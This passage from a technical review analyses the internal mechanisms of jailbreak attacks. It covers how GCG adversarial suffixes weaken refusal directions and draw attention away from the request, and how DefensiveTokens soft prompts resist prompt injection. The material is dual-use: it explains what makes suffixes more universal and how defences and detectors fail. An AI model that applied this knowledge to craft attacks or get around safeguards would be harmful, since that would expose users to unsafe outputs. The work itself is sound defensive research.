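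Orthogonal shift still has some effect, however, and in Llama-3.2 its coefficient is half as large as the one for push. When Ball and colleagues rewarded orthogonal shift in GCG's loss, success in that model rose from 1.45% (29 successes) to 2.65% (53 successes) at the best setting, a larger relative gain than they got from rewarding push. The sample was much smaller than the one for push, so the comparison between the two rewards is shaky. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a suffix works only by pushing against a single direction.

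In Vicuna and Llama-2, the joint coefficient for orthogonal shift is negative, so larger shifts go with less success. This may be because orthogonal shift measures only how far the activation moved sideways, not where it went. One suffix could move it somewhere that encourages an answer, while another could move it just as far and garble the request. The sign of the coefficient could then depend on the mix of these two kinds of suffix.

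If refusal depends on more than one direction, some of the orthogonal movement may also be suppression. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) identifies three further directions that carry refusal in 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models. Ablating only those three reduced refusals from 95% to 27% in Gemma and from 96% to 59% in Qwen, more than ablating the main direction did. A suffix that acted on them would produce an orthogonal shift even if it only weakened refusal.

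*Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) also tests the suppression account, by optimizing suffixes to shrink the component along the refusal direction instead of to produce GCG's usual target, an agreeable opening. On Llama-2 7B, the most effective version left 91% of replies without a stock refusal phrase, compared with 76% for ordinary GCG and 39% with no suffix. But a classifier judged only 1% of those replies harmful, whereas ablating the direction produced harmful replies to 62% of requests. The suffixes may have reduced the component much less thoroughly than ablation does, or their other effects may have made the answers worse. The paper also tested suffixes optimized for output on larger models under a limited compute budget, and their success rate fell from 58% on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to zero on the 12-billion-parameter version. The suffixes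 aimed at the refusal direction were tried only on Llama-2.

### Concepts that shift before the reply

A single refusal direction can show that a suffix moved the activation, but it gives little information about where the activation went. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) looked at many directions at once, using 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as refusing and providing help with a biological weapon. For each pair, they had language models write 1,000 stories expressing each side, then took the difference between the two sides' mean activations to get an axis with a named concept at each end.

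They generated GCG suffixes for 520 AdvBench requests and 100 requests from another benchmark, on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. At the last token before the reply, they averaged the activations over requests and measured how far the suffixes moved the average along each axis v:

Δc = cos(x̄ without suffix, v) − cos(x̄ with suffix, v)

A positive value means movement away from the first concept and towards its opposite. The largest shifts were mostly towards unsafe concepts. Qwen3-8B moved towards generating prohibited content and complying with requests framed as hypothetical, Llama-3.1-8B towards gaming a preference model, and Gemma-2-9B towards disclosing secrets during role-play. These shifts occurred before the models had produced any tokens, so they can't be a result of the models having already begun to comply.

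The names may be misleading. Llama's ten largest shifts on AdvBench also included movement from "inclusive design" to "exclusive design" and from "guilt" to "innocence", which have no obvious connection with the requests. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a large projection may come from a correlated direction instead of the named concept. They compared requests with suffixes to bare requests, not to requests with random text, so any string of gibberish could cause some of the movement. That might explain why one of Qwen's three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher.

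The shift alone also doesn't determine whether an attack succeeds. The largest AdvBench shift was about 0.15 in both Llama and Gemma, but the attacks succeeded on 38% of requests in Llama and only 10% in Gemma. Cosines from different models aren't strictly comparable, but Gemma's averages come mostly from failed attacks.

Scherbakov and colleagues then tried to reverse the shift. For each model, they took the five axes along which the activation had shifted most at one late layer and pushed it back along each of them, at the last input token only. The table gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of the replies to the attacked AdvBench requests.

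| Model | No steering | Steering back | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

The intervention worked well in Qwen, partly in Llama and hardly at all in Gemma, though Gemma's score was already low. The random directions also produced a fair amount of the effect in Qwen, presumably because a large disturbance just before the reply can break an attack that depends on precise activations. Pushing further in the suffix's own direction made little difference, raising Qwen's score to at most 0.586.

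Steering back caused almost no refusals on 100 ordinary instructions, with a maximum of 0.6%. These instructions may be as far from refusal as the earlier question about pasta. *TERM* (2026) describes a defence that modifies the residual stream, and includes results on XSTest, a more difficult set of harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the defence moved GCG prompts towards the refusal direction and harmless XSTest prompts away from it. Because the defence doesn't use the refusal direction, this movement is better evidence than it would be if the defence had aimed for it.

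### Removing a signal or adding one

Steering an activation back towards refusal does not prove that the suffix had removed something, because steering can also work by overpowering an unrelated signal that favours compliance. Measurements along these axes are no more decisive. A move away from "refusing" is by construction a move towards "providing". The refusal direction has the same ambiguity because it is a difference between two means. A lower component along it could mean that the activation lost something typical of harmful requests or gained something typical of harmless ones.

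*JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured the two possibilities at separate places in the network. An attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights and adds its own output to the residual stream. He and colleagues calculated how much each head's output favoured a refusing first word, such as "Sorry", over an agreeing one, such as "Sure". In each model, they picked out a refusal head, which contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and an affirmation head, which contributed most to accepting harmless ones. They scaled the scores to average 1 for the refusal head on harmful requests and for the affirmation head on harmless ones.

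| Model | Affirmation head, bare harmful request | Affirmation head, with GCG suffix | Refusal head, with GCG suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −0.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Llama-2 13B | −0.15 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.34 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Vicuna 13B | −0.08 | 0.99 | 0.73 |

In Llama-2 7B, the suffixes left the refusal head unchanged and raised the affirmation head almost to its level on harmless requests. The refusal head weakened somewhat in three of the other models, but never moved more than about a third of the way to its harmless level. He et al. conclude that every jailbreak they studied both suppresses refusal components and strengthens affirmative ones. For GCG, their figures support the strengthening much better than the suppression. When they translated the activations for one GCG prompt into words, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among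 the top five candidates, with "Sure" well ahead in the last layers.

The conflict with the results on the refusal direction is weaker than it may seem. Ball and colleagues found a strong effect of suffix push in Llama-2 7B too, but they measured the whole residual stream, to which many heads contribute, so one refusal head can stay active while others weaken. He and colleagues also didn't intervene on the two heads, so the affirmation head may reflect a decision the model makes elsewhere.

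An added affirmative signal may also do more than push the model towards the word "Sure". When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's reply with an agreeable opening, GCG suffixes still increased the attack's success. A suffix that only produced such an opening should have added nothing, so GCG suffixes must also affect what happens after the first few words.

Removing the refusal signal can be enough to make a model comply, at least in some models. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports that suppressing one safety feature can make a model comply with an unchanged request, without any harmful feature becoming active. It also found that under natural-language jailbreaks in Qwen3-8B, six of ten safety features became less active while receiving more suppression, so the jailbreaks were suppressing these features and not just failing to activate them. *Understanding Refusal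 in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise found that the activity of refusal features fell sharply when reworded requests succeeded, while harm features changed less consistently.

If optimized suffixes act in the same way, removing and adding may be two stages of one process, in which the suffix adds activity early in the network and that activity suppresses refusal later. Researchers could use activation patching to separate the stages. They could restore only the refusal component in one attacked run, restore everything except that component in another, and compare how many refusals return. They would need to do this at several layers, since a signal that looks like an addition at layer 10 may have become a missing refusal by layer 20. Arditi and colleagues trace part of the lost refusal signal in Qwen 1.8B to attention heads that normally attend to the harmful request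 but attend to the suffix instead.

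## The view that adversarial suffixes take over the model's attention

An adversarial suffix comes after the request, so it can't change the activations on the request's tokens. If it weakens the refusal signal, it must do so at the template tokens just before the reply, which receive information about the request only through attention. On the attention view, the suffix draws this attention to itself, so the template tokens receive less information from the harmful request and more from the suffix. The model then starts its reply without the activity that normally leads to a refusal.

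### Eight heads in Qwen 1.8B

Arditi and colleagues looked for this effect in the experiment where they ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests with one adversarial suffix. An attention head gives each position j a weight aⱼ, multiplies a vector vⱼ computed from that position by the weight, and adds up the results:

o = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

The head's direct contribution to the refusal direction is the component of this output along r̂:

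r̂ · o = a₁(r̂ · v₁) + a₂(r̂ · v₂) + …

They computed this for the heads at the last token before the reply and picked the eight with the largest contributions on harmful requests. These contributions were far lower with the adversarial suffix than with a random suffix or no suffix. The heads' attention weights also shifted to the adversarial suffix from the request, where they are normally concentrated, which may explain the drop.

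Suppose the vectors from the request's tokens each have a component of 10 along the refusal direction, and those from all other tokens have none. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the request contributes 8 to the refusal signal. If the suffix reduces that share to 20%, the head contributes 2. The request's tokens carry the same information in both cases, but less of it reaches the position where the reply begins.

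Arditi and colleagues chose the eight heads because they were strong on bare harmful requests, so their contributions might look weaker in almost any other condition. The random suffixes control for this. A bigger problem is that a head's attention depends on the activation at the attending token, which earlier layers have already changed. The shift in these eight heads could therefore result from something the suffix did in those layers. Showing that the shift causes the loss of refusal would require forcing the heads' attention back onto the request and checking whether the refusals return.

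### The path through the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly and on many more suffixes. They had noticed that GCG suffixes vary widely in universality, the share of harmful requests on which a suffix works, and wanted to know what the most universal ones have in common. Their main analysis uses 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, and they also studied Qwen and Llama models.

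The reply's tokens can attend to an adversarial suffix directly, or they can attend to template tokens that have attended to the suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to block the path from the suffix to the final template tokens, leaving the direct route open, and the attacks largely stopped working. They call the mechanism shallow because it depends on the few tokens immediately before the reply.

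Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens does more than prevent the model from choosing "Sure" as its first word there. The path still mattered when Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied an affirmative opening themselves. The reply's later tokens can continue to attend to the template positions, so whatever the suffix changes there can affect the answer well after the first word.

Knockout tests whether a path is necessary. To test whether the activity at the end of that path is sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching on 300 matched pairs. They copied activations at the template tokens from runs where the attack succeeded into runs where it didn't, and this made the model more likely to comply. Together, the two experiments provide much stronger evidence than the attention pattern in Qwen 1.8B, because each changed the suspected cause and measured the effect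 on the reply.

These tokens may be so important because developers use the same template throughout safety training. The template always sits between the request and the refusal or answer that the model learns to give, so the model may learn to settle on a refusal there. This would also help explain why adding even one character to the end of the template can make some models answer unsafe requests.

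Blocking the suffix in a knockout experiment removes its contribution, but it also gives its share of attention to the remaining tokens, because attention weights must add up to one. Suppose a template token puts 20% of its attention on the request, 60% on the suffix and 20% elsewhere. If the suffix is blocked and the remaining weights keep the same proportions, the request gets 50%. Either the loss of the suffix's contribution or the extra attention to the request could bring back the refusal, so knockout doesn't show whether the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding something of its own.

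### Measuring dominance

Attention weights alone are a poor measure of how much a token affects the result, because a head multiplies each weight by a vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 1 contributes less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 20. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured the contributions themselves. Let y be the total attention output at a template token, and let c be the part of it that comes from some group of tokens, such as the suffix. The dominance score of that group is

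D = (c · y) / |y|²

If the total output is y = (4, 0), then |y|² = 16. If the request contributes (1, 1), its score is (1 × 4 + 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.25. If the suffix contributes (3, −1), its score is (3 × 4 − 1 × 0) / 16 = 0.75. The contributions add up to y, so the scores of all the groups add up to 1, but a single score can be negative or exceed 1. If the request contributed (−1, 0) and the suffix (5, 0), the scores would be −0.25 and 1.25, because the contributions would point in opposite directions and the suffix's would be larger.

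By this measure, GCG suffixes contribute an unusually large part of the attention output at the template tokens. More universal suffixes also tend to be more dominant. The correlation is 0.55, so dominance accounts for roughly 30% of the variation in universality (the correlation squared). That is substantial for a single number that ignores the suffix's wording, but most of the variation has other sources. The correlation could also arise if dominance and universality both depended on a third property, such as how thoroughly the attacker optimized the suffix.

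Ben-Tov and colleagues tested for a causal link by weakening the suspected contributions. In practice, a defender doesn't know in advance where a suffix begins, so their method covers everything that the template tokens receive from the user's input. It selects the 1% of these contributions with the highest attention and scales each one down to a small fraction of its size, such as a tenth. This cut attack success from 60% to between 9% and 24%, and slightly reduced the model's utility. The 60% is an artefact of how they assembled the test prompts, so the relative reduction is more informative. The damping stopped between 60% and 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

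Damping also addresses part of the complication with knockout, because it shrinks the suffix's contribution without shifting the attention it receives to the request. In the example above, the suffix's contribution shrinks from (3, −1) to (0.3, −0.1), while the request's stays at (1, 1). The total becomes (1.3, 0.9), and the request's dominance rises from 0.25 to 0.88. If the second axis is the refusal direction, the refusal component rises from 0 to 0.9. The success of damping therefore suggests that the suffix works partly through what it adds, and not only by drawing attention away from the request. Damping doesn't separate these two effects perfectly, because the network rescales its activations afterwards, which can enlarge the request's contribution as well.

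Rewarding suffixes during optimization for drawing more attention from the template tokens also strengthened the mechanism and increased universality, up to fivefold in some cases. Because weakening and strengthening the mechanism both had the expected effect, dominance is unlikely to be just a by-product of a good suffix.

The score can also help detect attacks. Ben-Tov and colleagues select the roughly 2% of heads where dominance differs most between harmless and adversarial prompts, and flag inputs that score highly on them. An adaptive attacker would try to keep dominance low while still getting the model to comply. If such attacks were easy to find, that would count against both the detector and the attention view, since on that view a suffix with low dominance shouldn't work well.

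### Attention slipping

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, report a similar pattern in larger models and for attacks that use readable text. They measured how much attention the last input token pays to the harmful request, summed over the request's tokens. For each head, they divided this total by the total without any attack:

attention rate = attention to the request with the attack / attention to the request alone

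A rate of 1 means the added text has taken no attention away from the request, and a rate of 0.3 means the head's attention to the request has fallen by 70%. The experiment used GCG to optimize 60-token suffixes for 100 AdvBench requests on Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B. The rates fell during optimization in all four models. In Gemma2-9B, the median across all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 at the start to about 0.3 at the end.

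The starting value is a rough control. Any 60 tokens of extra text will take some attention from the request, and the unoptimized suffix had taken about a fifth of it in the median head. Optimizing the tokens caused the larger drop that followed. However, the median treats all heads alike, so a drop from 1% to 0.3% in one head counts as much as a drop from 60% to 18% in another, though the second probably matters far more. Unlike the measurements on Qwen 1.8B, the figure also doesn't single out heads that contribute to refusal.

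Hu and colleagues then tested two other attacks. AutoDAN refines a readable template that surrounds the request, and many-shot jailbreaking puts examples of a model complying before the request. These attacks don't always progress clearly from failure to success, so Hu and colleagues took finished prompts and replaced 100%, 50%, 25%, 12.5% or none of the added text with the letter "x". Attack success increased and the attention rate fell as they kept more of the original text.

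This shows that the pattern isn't specific to unreadable suffixes, but it is weaker evidence of cause than knockout. Restoring an attack's text also restores the effects of any role-play, persuasion or examples that work in some other way. Attention would also move towards the restored text if that text merely gave the model more to process than a row of identical letters.

The same limit applies to their results for two existing defences, SmoothLLM and Token Highlighter, which perturb the tokens of the prompt. As Hu and colleagues made either defence stronger, fewer attacks succeeded and more attention went to the request. But perturbing an optimized suffix tends to break it, and a broken suffix would draw less attention even if attention had played no part in its success.

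A defence called Attention Sharpening acts on attention directly. An attention head normally gives a token with score s a weight proportional to eˢ. Sharpening replaces eˢ with e^(s/T), where the temperature T is less than 1, so high-scoring tokens get more of the weight and low-scoring ones get less. The total attention to the prompt stays the same.

Lowering the softmax temperature T shifts attention toward the highest-scoring tokens, so it helps the request only if those tokens are in the request. Suppose one alarming word in the request has a score of 2 and 60 suffix tokens each have a score of 0. At T = 1, the word gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 60), or 11% of the attention. At T = 0.5, it gets 54.6 / (54.6 + 60), or 48%, because the suffix had drawn most of the attention through its number of tokens rather than high scores. If the word instead has a score of 1 and a single suffix token has a score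 of 2, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 makes the takeover worse, reducing the word's share from 27% to 12%.

Hu and colleagues expect the defence to work whether attention concentrates on the request or on the attack text. In the first case, the model's safety training should take effect. In the second, the model may lose track of the request and fail to give a useful harmful answer. They evaluated the defence on GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models. The win rate is the share of ordinary instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to that of an older reference model.

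| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without defence | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, sharpening stopped about half of the attacks and lowered the win rate by two or three points, close to Token Highlighter's results. This shows that the attacks are sensitive to changes in attention, though a quarter to three quarters of them still succeeded. The result only weakly supports the idea that the attacks work by taking attention away from the request, because the second of the two expected effects involves even less attention to the request. Counting refusals and confused answers separately would help show which effect was responsible.

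### Are suffix tokens attention sinks?

A more specific account of the takeover involves attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information. The usual example is the token that marks the beginning of a text. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

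A widely discussed explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant to what the head computes, so the head puts its attention on a token with little content, where it does relatively little harm. Tokens other than the beginning token can also act as sinks. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, distinguish a class of sinks that behaves differently from the beginning token.

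*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) reports that the tokens in adversarial suffixes are prone to becoming attention sinks, and that this affects whether attacks succeed. Strengthening their influence as sinks raised the attack success rate by up to 276%, and weakening it lowered the rate by up to 84%. These changes are relative, so a 276% increase would take a success rate of 10% to about 38%. The pattern held for several models and kinds of suffix attack.

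The paper also finds that sink tokens perturb the residual stream along the refusal direction, and that these perturbations accumulate from layer to layer until the activation is much less aligned with refusal. If so, taking over attention and suppressing the refusal signal are parts of one process. This would also fit Ball and colleagues' finding that a suffix is more likely to transfer when it pushes the activation further away from refusal.

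This result partly conflicts with the usual idea of a sink. Su and colleagues require a sink to have both very high attention and little information. A token that steers the model away from refusal may have no readable meaning, but it has a specific effect on the output, which a beginning token is not supposed to have. Perhaps suffixes attract attention through the mechanism that creates sinks, and the attention that would otherwise have gone somewhere harmless then carries a harmful contribution.

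How many suffix tokens count as sinks also depends on the definition. One criterion in the survey adds up all the attention that a token receives and compares this total with the average over the prompt:

token j is a sink if Aⱼ > τ × (average of all totals)

The attention weights from each position add up to 1, so the total attention a token receives averages exactly 1. With τ = 1,000, an example value in the survey, a sink would need a total of more than 1,000, which is impossible in a 100-token prompt. The threshold is also harder to meet for tokens near the end of a prompt, because few later tokens can attend to them. A suffix token can therefore dominate the template tokens without counting as a sink, so studies of suffix sinks in short prompts need a criterion that accounts for token position and prompt length.

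### Adversarial tokens before the request

If attacks work by taking over the attention of the tokens near the reply, their success should depend on receiving a lot of that attention. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, found successful attacks that don't fit this pattern. They ran GCG on 100 AdvBench requests, once with the optimized tokens after the request, as usual, and once with them before it. GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded.

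| Model | Tokens before the request | Tokens after the request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 40% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 91% |

Neither position was consistently better. Moving the tokens after optimization also helped in some cases. Eddoubi and colleagues tested suffixes optimized on Llama-2 against Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded on 24% of requests in their original position, and on 73% when success in either position counted. The second figure gives each attack two chances instead of one. The researchers also didn't test random text in front of the request, which might be enough to disrupt a model as weakly guarded as Vicuna. Even so, strings optimized for one position can clearly work in the other.

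Eddoubi and colleagues then measured the average attention in successful attacks from the tokens of GCG's target output to the adversarial tokens and to the request. With suffixes, the later layers attended more to the adversarial tokens, as earlier work had found. With prefixes, most layers attended mainly to the request, and only some early layers attended more to the adversarial tokens. They show this pattern for Llama-2 and report the same trend in the other models. An attack can therefore succeed without high attention to the adversarial tokens in the middle and later layers.

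The result is a serious problem for the attention view as a general account of adversarial tokens, but less of one if the view is meant to explain only suffixes. Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the activations on the request's tokens before the template tokens attend to them. In later layers, the template tokens could then attend almost entirely to the request and still receive information the prefix has altered.

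The measurements also differ in position, since Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the flow of information into the template tokens, while Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the output tokens that follow them. A prefix could strongly influence the template tokens but receive little attention once the reply has begun. Attention weights also leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, so a prefix with a modest weight could still have a high dominance score.

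These findings are also compatible with those of Hu and colleagues, who saw attention to the request fall in many-shot jailbreaking, where the attack text comes first. Hu and colleagues compared attention to the request with and without the attack, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues compared attention to the request with attention to the adversarial tokens. Suppose the request receives 40% of the attention when it stands alone. With an equally long prefix in front of it, the request receives 15%, the prefix receives 10%, and the rest goes to the beginning and template tokens. The attention rate is 15 / 40, or about 0.38, which Hu and colleagues would count as slipping. The request still receives more attention than the prefix, as Eddoubi and colleagues found.

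Two knockout experiments could show which route a successful prefix uses. One would block attention from the request's tokens to the prefix, and the other from the template tokens to the prefix. If only the first stopped the attack, the prefix would be working by changing how the model processes the request. The same experiments would be useful for defensive prefixes, which also come before the request and may have effects that are just as hard to see in the attention weights near the reply.

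### The direction of the contribution

The largest gap in the evidence on suffixes is about what the dominant contribution contains. In the earlier example, the second axis is the refusal direction and the request contributes (1, 1). If a suffix contributes (3, −1), the total is (4, 0), the suffix's dominance is 0.75, and the refusal component is 0. If a suffix contributes (3, 1), the total is (4, 2) and its dominance is 14 / 20 = 0.70. The two suffixes are almost equally dominant, but the first cancels the request's refusal component and the second doubles it.

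An attack or a defence could therefore have high dominance. RPO's defensive string also comes after the user's input, where it could dominate the template tokens as strongly as a GCG suffix does and push them towards refusal. The size of a suffix's contribution explains how it can have a large effect, but what that effect is depends on the contribution's direction. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested one variant of their measure that takes direction into account, but most of their evidence concerns size. A fuller test would keep the length of the suffix's contribution fixed, rotate it away from its usual direction, and check whether the attack still works.

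The role of the MLP layers is also largely untested. Dominance measures only the attention output, but an MLP transforms the result at every layer and can turn a contribution perpendicular to the refusal direction into a change in the refusal signal. Suppose an MLP produces a refusal signal of max(0, h − s), where h is a harm signal from the request and s is a signal from the suffix along such a perpendicular direction. With h = 5 and s = 0, the output is 5. If the suffix raises s to 4, the output falls to 1, although h hasn't changed. Examining only the attention output would miss this effect on refusal.

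An MLP of this kind could help explain the finding in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin et al., 2026) that the refusal signal can fall while some heads keep responding to harm. It would also limit what the knockout results imply, because blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix stops the suffix's signal from reaching the MLPs at those positions. The attack would therefore fail whether attention or the MLPs suppressed refusal. Patching could distinguish the two by copying only the attention outputs at the template tokens, layer by layer, from an undefended run without the suffix into the attacked run, then doing the same with only the MLP outputs.

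## The view that defensive tokens make the model ignore the attack

Refusing is the wrong response to a prompt injection, because the model still needs to do the user's task. The injected instruction may also be harmless. When Chen and colleagues tested DefensiveTokens, the injections included a question about what beds are for and an order to print a single word, and a model has no reason to refuse either. Making the model refuse more readily would do little against such attacks, and when it did cause a refusal, the user would not get the answer they asked for.

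The attack's instructions are wrong to follow because of where they come from. One view is that learned defensive tokens reduce the influence of these instructions on the reply. The outputs of defended models fit this view well, but there is much less evidence about what happens inside the models.

### Results with five vectors

Chen and colleagues placed their five vectors before the whole input, including the beginning-of-text token. Each vector has 4,096 entries in the Llama models, so training adjusts 20,480 numbers. Training uses about 51,000 examples, half of which contain an injection. A developer can leave the vectors out when the data come from a trusted source, and the model then behaves exactly as it did before.

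The largest benchmark, TaskTracker, has over 31,000 prompts with hand-designed injections. Averaged over the four models, these injections succeeded 27% of the time with no defence and 0.24% of the time with DefensiveTokens. The vectors hardly reduced the quality of answers to the ordinary instructions in AlpacaFarm. A judge model rated these answers above those of an older GPT-4 model about 30% of the time, with or without the vectors.

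A written reminder not to follow instructions in the data didn't help on TaskTracker, where average attack success stayed at 27%. Written reminders can work well against jailbreaks when they build on strong safety training, but ignoring instructions in data doesn't seem to be a tendency that reminders can trigger as easily in these models. Repeating the user's task after the data lowered attack success to 11%, perhaps because it put the legitimate instruction close to the reply.

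DefensiveTokens worked much less well against GCG. Chen and colleagues let the attack optimize a string after the injection with full knowledge of the vectors, and the defense lowered average success only from 95.2% to 48.8%. For comparison, they trained the models' weights on the same data with the same loss, a method called StruQ. One version trained all the weights, and the other trained a LoRA adapter, a compact update that amounts to 0.34% of the weights. The table gives GCG's success rates.

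| Model | No defence | DefensiveTokens | StruQ, adapter | StruQ, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% |

On Llama3-8B, the attack succeeded 8 to 13 times as often against the vectors as against the retrained models. The gap was much smaller on Llama3.1, and on Falcon3 the vectors did better than the adapter, which has over a thousand times as many trainable numbers. The Llama3-8B result suggests that a prefix can't change the model enough to resist a determined attacker, but a general limit of this kind can't explain the whole pattern. Retrained models also aren't a dependable benchmark. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found StruQ less effective than previously reported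 when tested on more varied user tasks and injected tasks.

### What a prefix can change in a frozen model

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses what prefix-tuning can do when the model's weights stay fixed. Prefix-tuning inserts learned vectors at every layer. It can do anything a soft prompt can, so its limits apply to soft prompts too.

When an attention head turns scores into weights, a prefix adds a term to the total by which the head divides, but it doesn't alter the other tokens' scores in that layer. If the prefix receives a share α of the attention, the weight aⱼ of every other token j shrinks by the same factor, and the head's output o becomes a mixture:

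aⱼ′ = (1 − α) aⱼ

o′ = α p + (1 − α) o

Here p is the vector that the head computes from the prefix. Suppose a head gives 15% of its attention to the user's instruction and 45% to an injection. If a prefix takes 60% of the attention, these shares fall to 6% and 18%, so the injection still gets three times as much as the instruction. A longer prefix can push the output in more directions, at most one per prefix vector, but it can't change that ratio.

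This holds exactly in the first attention layer. By the next layer, the prefix has changed the tokens' activations, so their scores can change too. Petrov and colleagues show that the new scores include a term that depends on the token receiving the attention, which a prefix could in principle use to mark injected text. Tokens that read like commands might attend strongly to the prefix in one layer, pick up a large amount of p, and receive lower scores in the next. For example, if the user's instruction has a score of 1 and the injection a score of 2, the instruction gets 27% of the attention split between them. Lowering the injection's score by 3 raises the instruction's share to 88%.

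The theory allows such a mechanism, but it doesn't show that DefensiveTokens use it. Training the weights allows more than adding tokens does, because it can also change how a head compares one token with another. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses a more direct method, training gates that let each head redistribute its attention according to the trust level the system assigns each token. A prefix can't redistribute attention in this way within a single layer.

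Petrov and colleagues tested the limits on small transformers. They trained a one-layer model to sort digits in ascending order, then tried to teach it descending order. Full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy and a prefix 0%. A prefix did much better at selecting from skills the model already had. When a model had been trained on four tasks with no indication of which one to perform, adding a prefix made it do the chosen task with at least 90% accuracy. In another experiment, on a counting task unlike anything in the original training, a LoRA adapter reached 92% and a prefix with the same number of parameters stayed at 0%, so the prefix didn't fail there for lack of parameters.

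Two other papers also find limits on what prompt tuning can do. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that there are small datasets a single-layer transformer cannot learn through prompt tuning. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), models predicted better with soft prompts than with ordinary tokens, but soft prompts couldn't optimally adapt a model trained on coins with random biases to a mixture of just two coins.

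DefensiveTokens could work within these limits by selecting a skill the model already has. Chat models can already treat a command as data, for example when a user asks for a translation of "close the door". On both Llama models, a single vector cut the success rate of hand-written injections on AlpacaFarm to below 1%, which is easier to explain if the vector selects an existing way of processing text. On Falcon3, attacks still succeeded 70% of the time with one vector and 5% with five, so selecting the skill may sometimes take more than one vector.

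This could also explain the GCG results on Llama3-8B. Training the weights may build a new mechanism, such as heads that reliably distinguish the instruction field from the data field. The prefix would only activate a mechanism the model already has, and an optimized string could switch it off again. Falcon3 doesn't fit this explanation well, since the adapter could also have built a new mechanism there but still did worse than the prefix vectors.

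Researchers disagree about how much the limits matter in large models. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can change attention patterns considerably. It uses essentially the same mixture formula, so much of the dispute is about how large α becomes and what counts as a change of pattern. The paper also predicts a weaker effect when the input is long relative to the prefix, as with five vectors in front of a long web page. On InjecAgent, a tool-use benchmark with very long prompts, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against DefensiveTokens and 0.6% against full StruQ, but most of that gap comes from Qwen2.5, and the vectors' training didn't cover tool use. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) argues that prompting can in principle be far more powerful, so the earlier limits may not hold for every set of weights.

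### Tokens at the start or at the end

Chen and colleagues also tried putting the vectors at the end of the input, on Llama3.1-8B. No hand-written injection succeeded, but the model's answers became much worse. Its win rate against the older GPT-4 model fell from 29% to 11% with one vector, 5% with five and 15% with twenty. With the same numbers of vectors at the start of the input, the win rate stayed at 28% or 29% and attack success was at most 0.5%.

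The early vectors were therefore better at keeping the model useful, but not at stopping attacks. The perfect security score at the end may mean little. An attack counted as successful only if the reply began with a particular word, so a model that had stopped giving sensible answers would also pass.

Chen and colleagues suggest that vectors at the start have more control over the output because they can attend to all the tokens after them. In a causal model, the later tokens attend to the vectors instead, but the hypothesis is still plausible with that correction. Unlike vectors at the end, vectors at the start can change the activations on the user's instruction and on the injected text, so they could mark the injection as the model reads it.

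The size of the vectors may be another reason for the poor answers, since such large vectors might do more damage right before the reply than at the start. In Llama3.1-8B, the absolute values of an ordinary embedding's entries add up to 34 on average, and those of a DefensiveToken to 4,332. Chen and colleagues see this as a sign that no ordinary tokens could provide a similar defence. But they started training from random vectors whose entries follow a standard normal distribution. The expected absolute value of such an entry is about 0.8, so 4,096 of them add up to roughly 3,270 before any training. Most of the size therefore comes from the starting point and is weak evidence of what the vectors learned. Twenty vectors that started as ordinary embeddings also stopped every hand-written injection, though the win rate fell to 26%.

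An earlier paper, *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), also found that trainable activations worked better before the input than between the input and the output. Its tasks were unrelated to security, so the advantage of early placement may be general.

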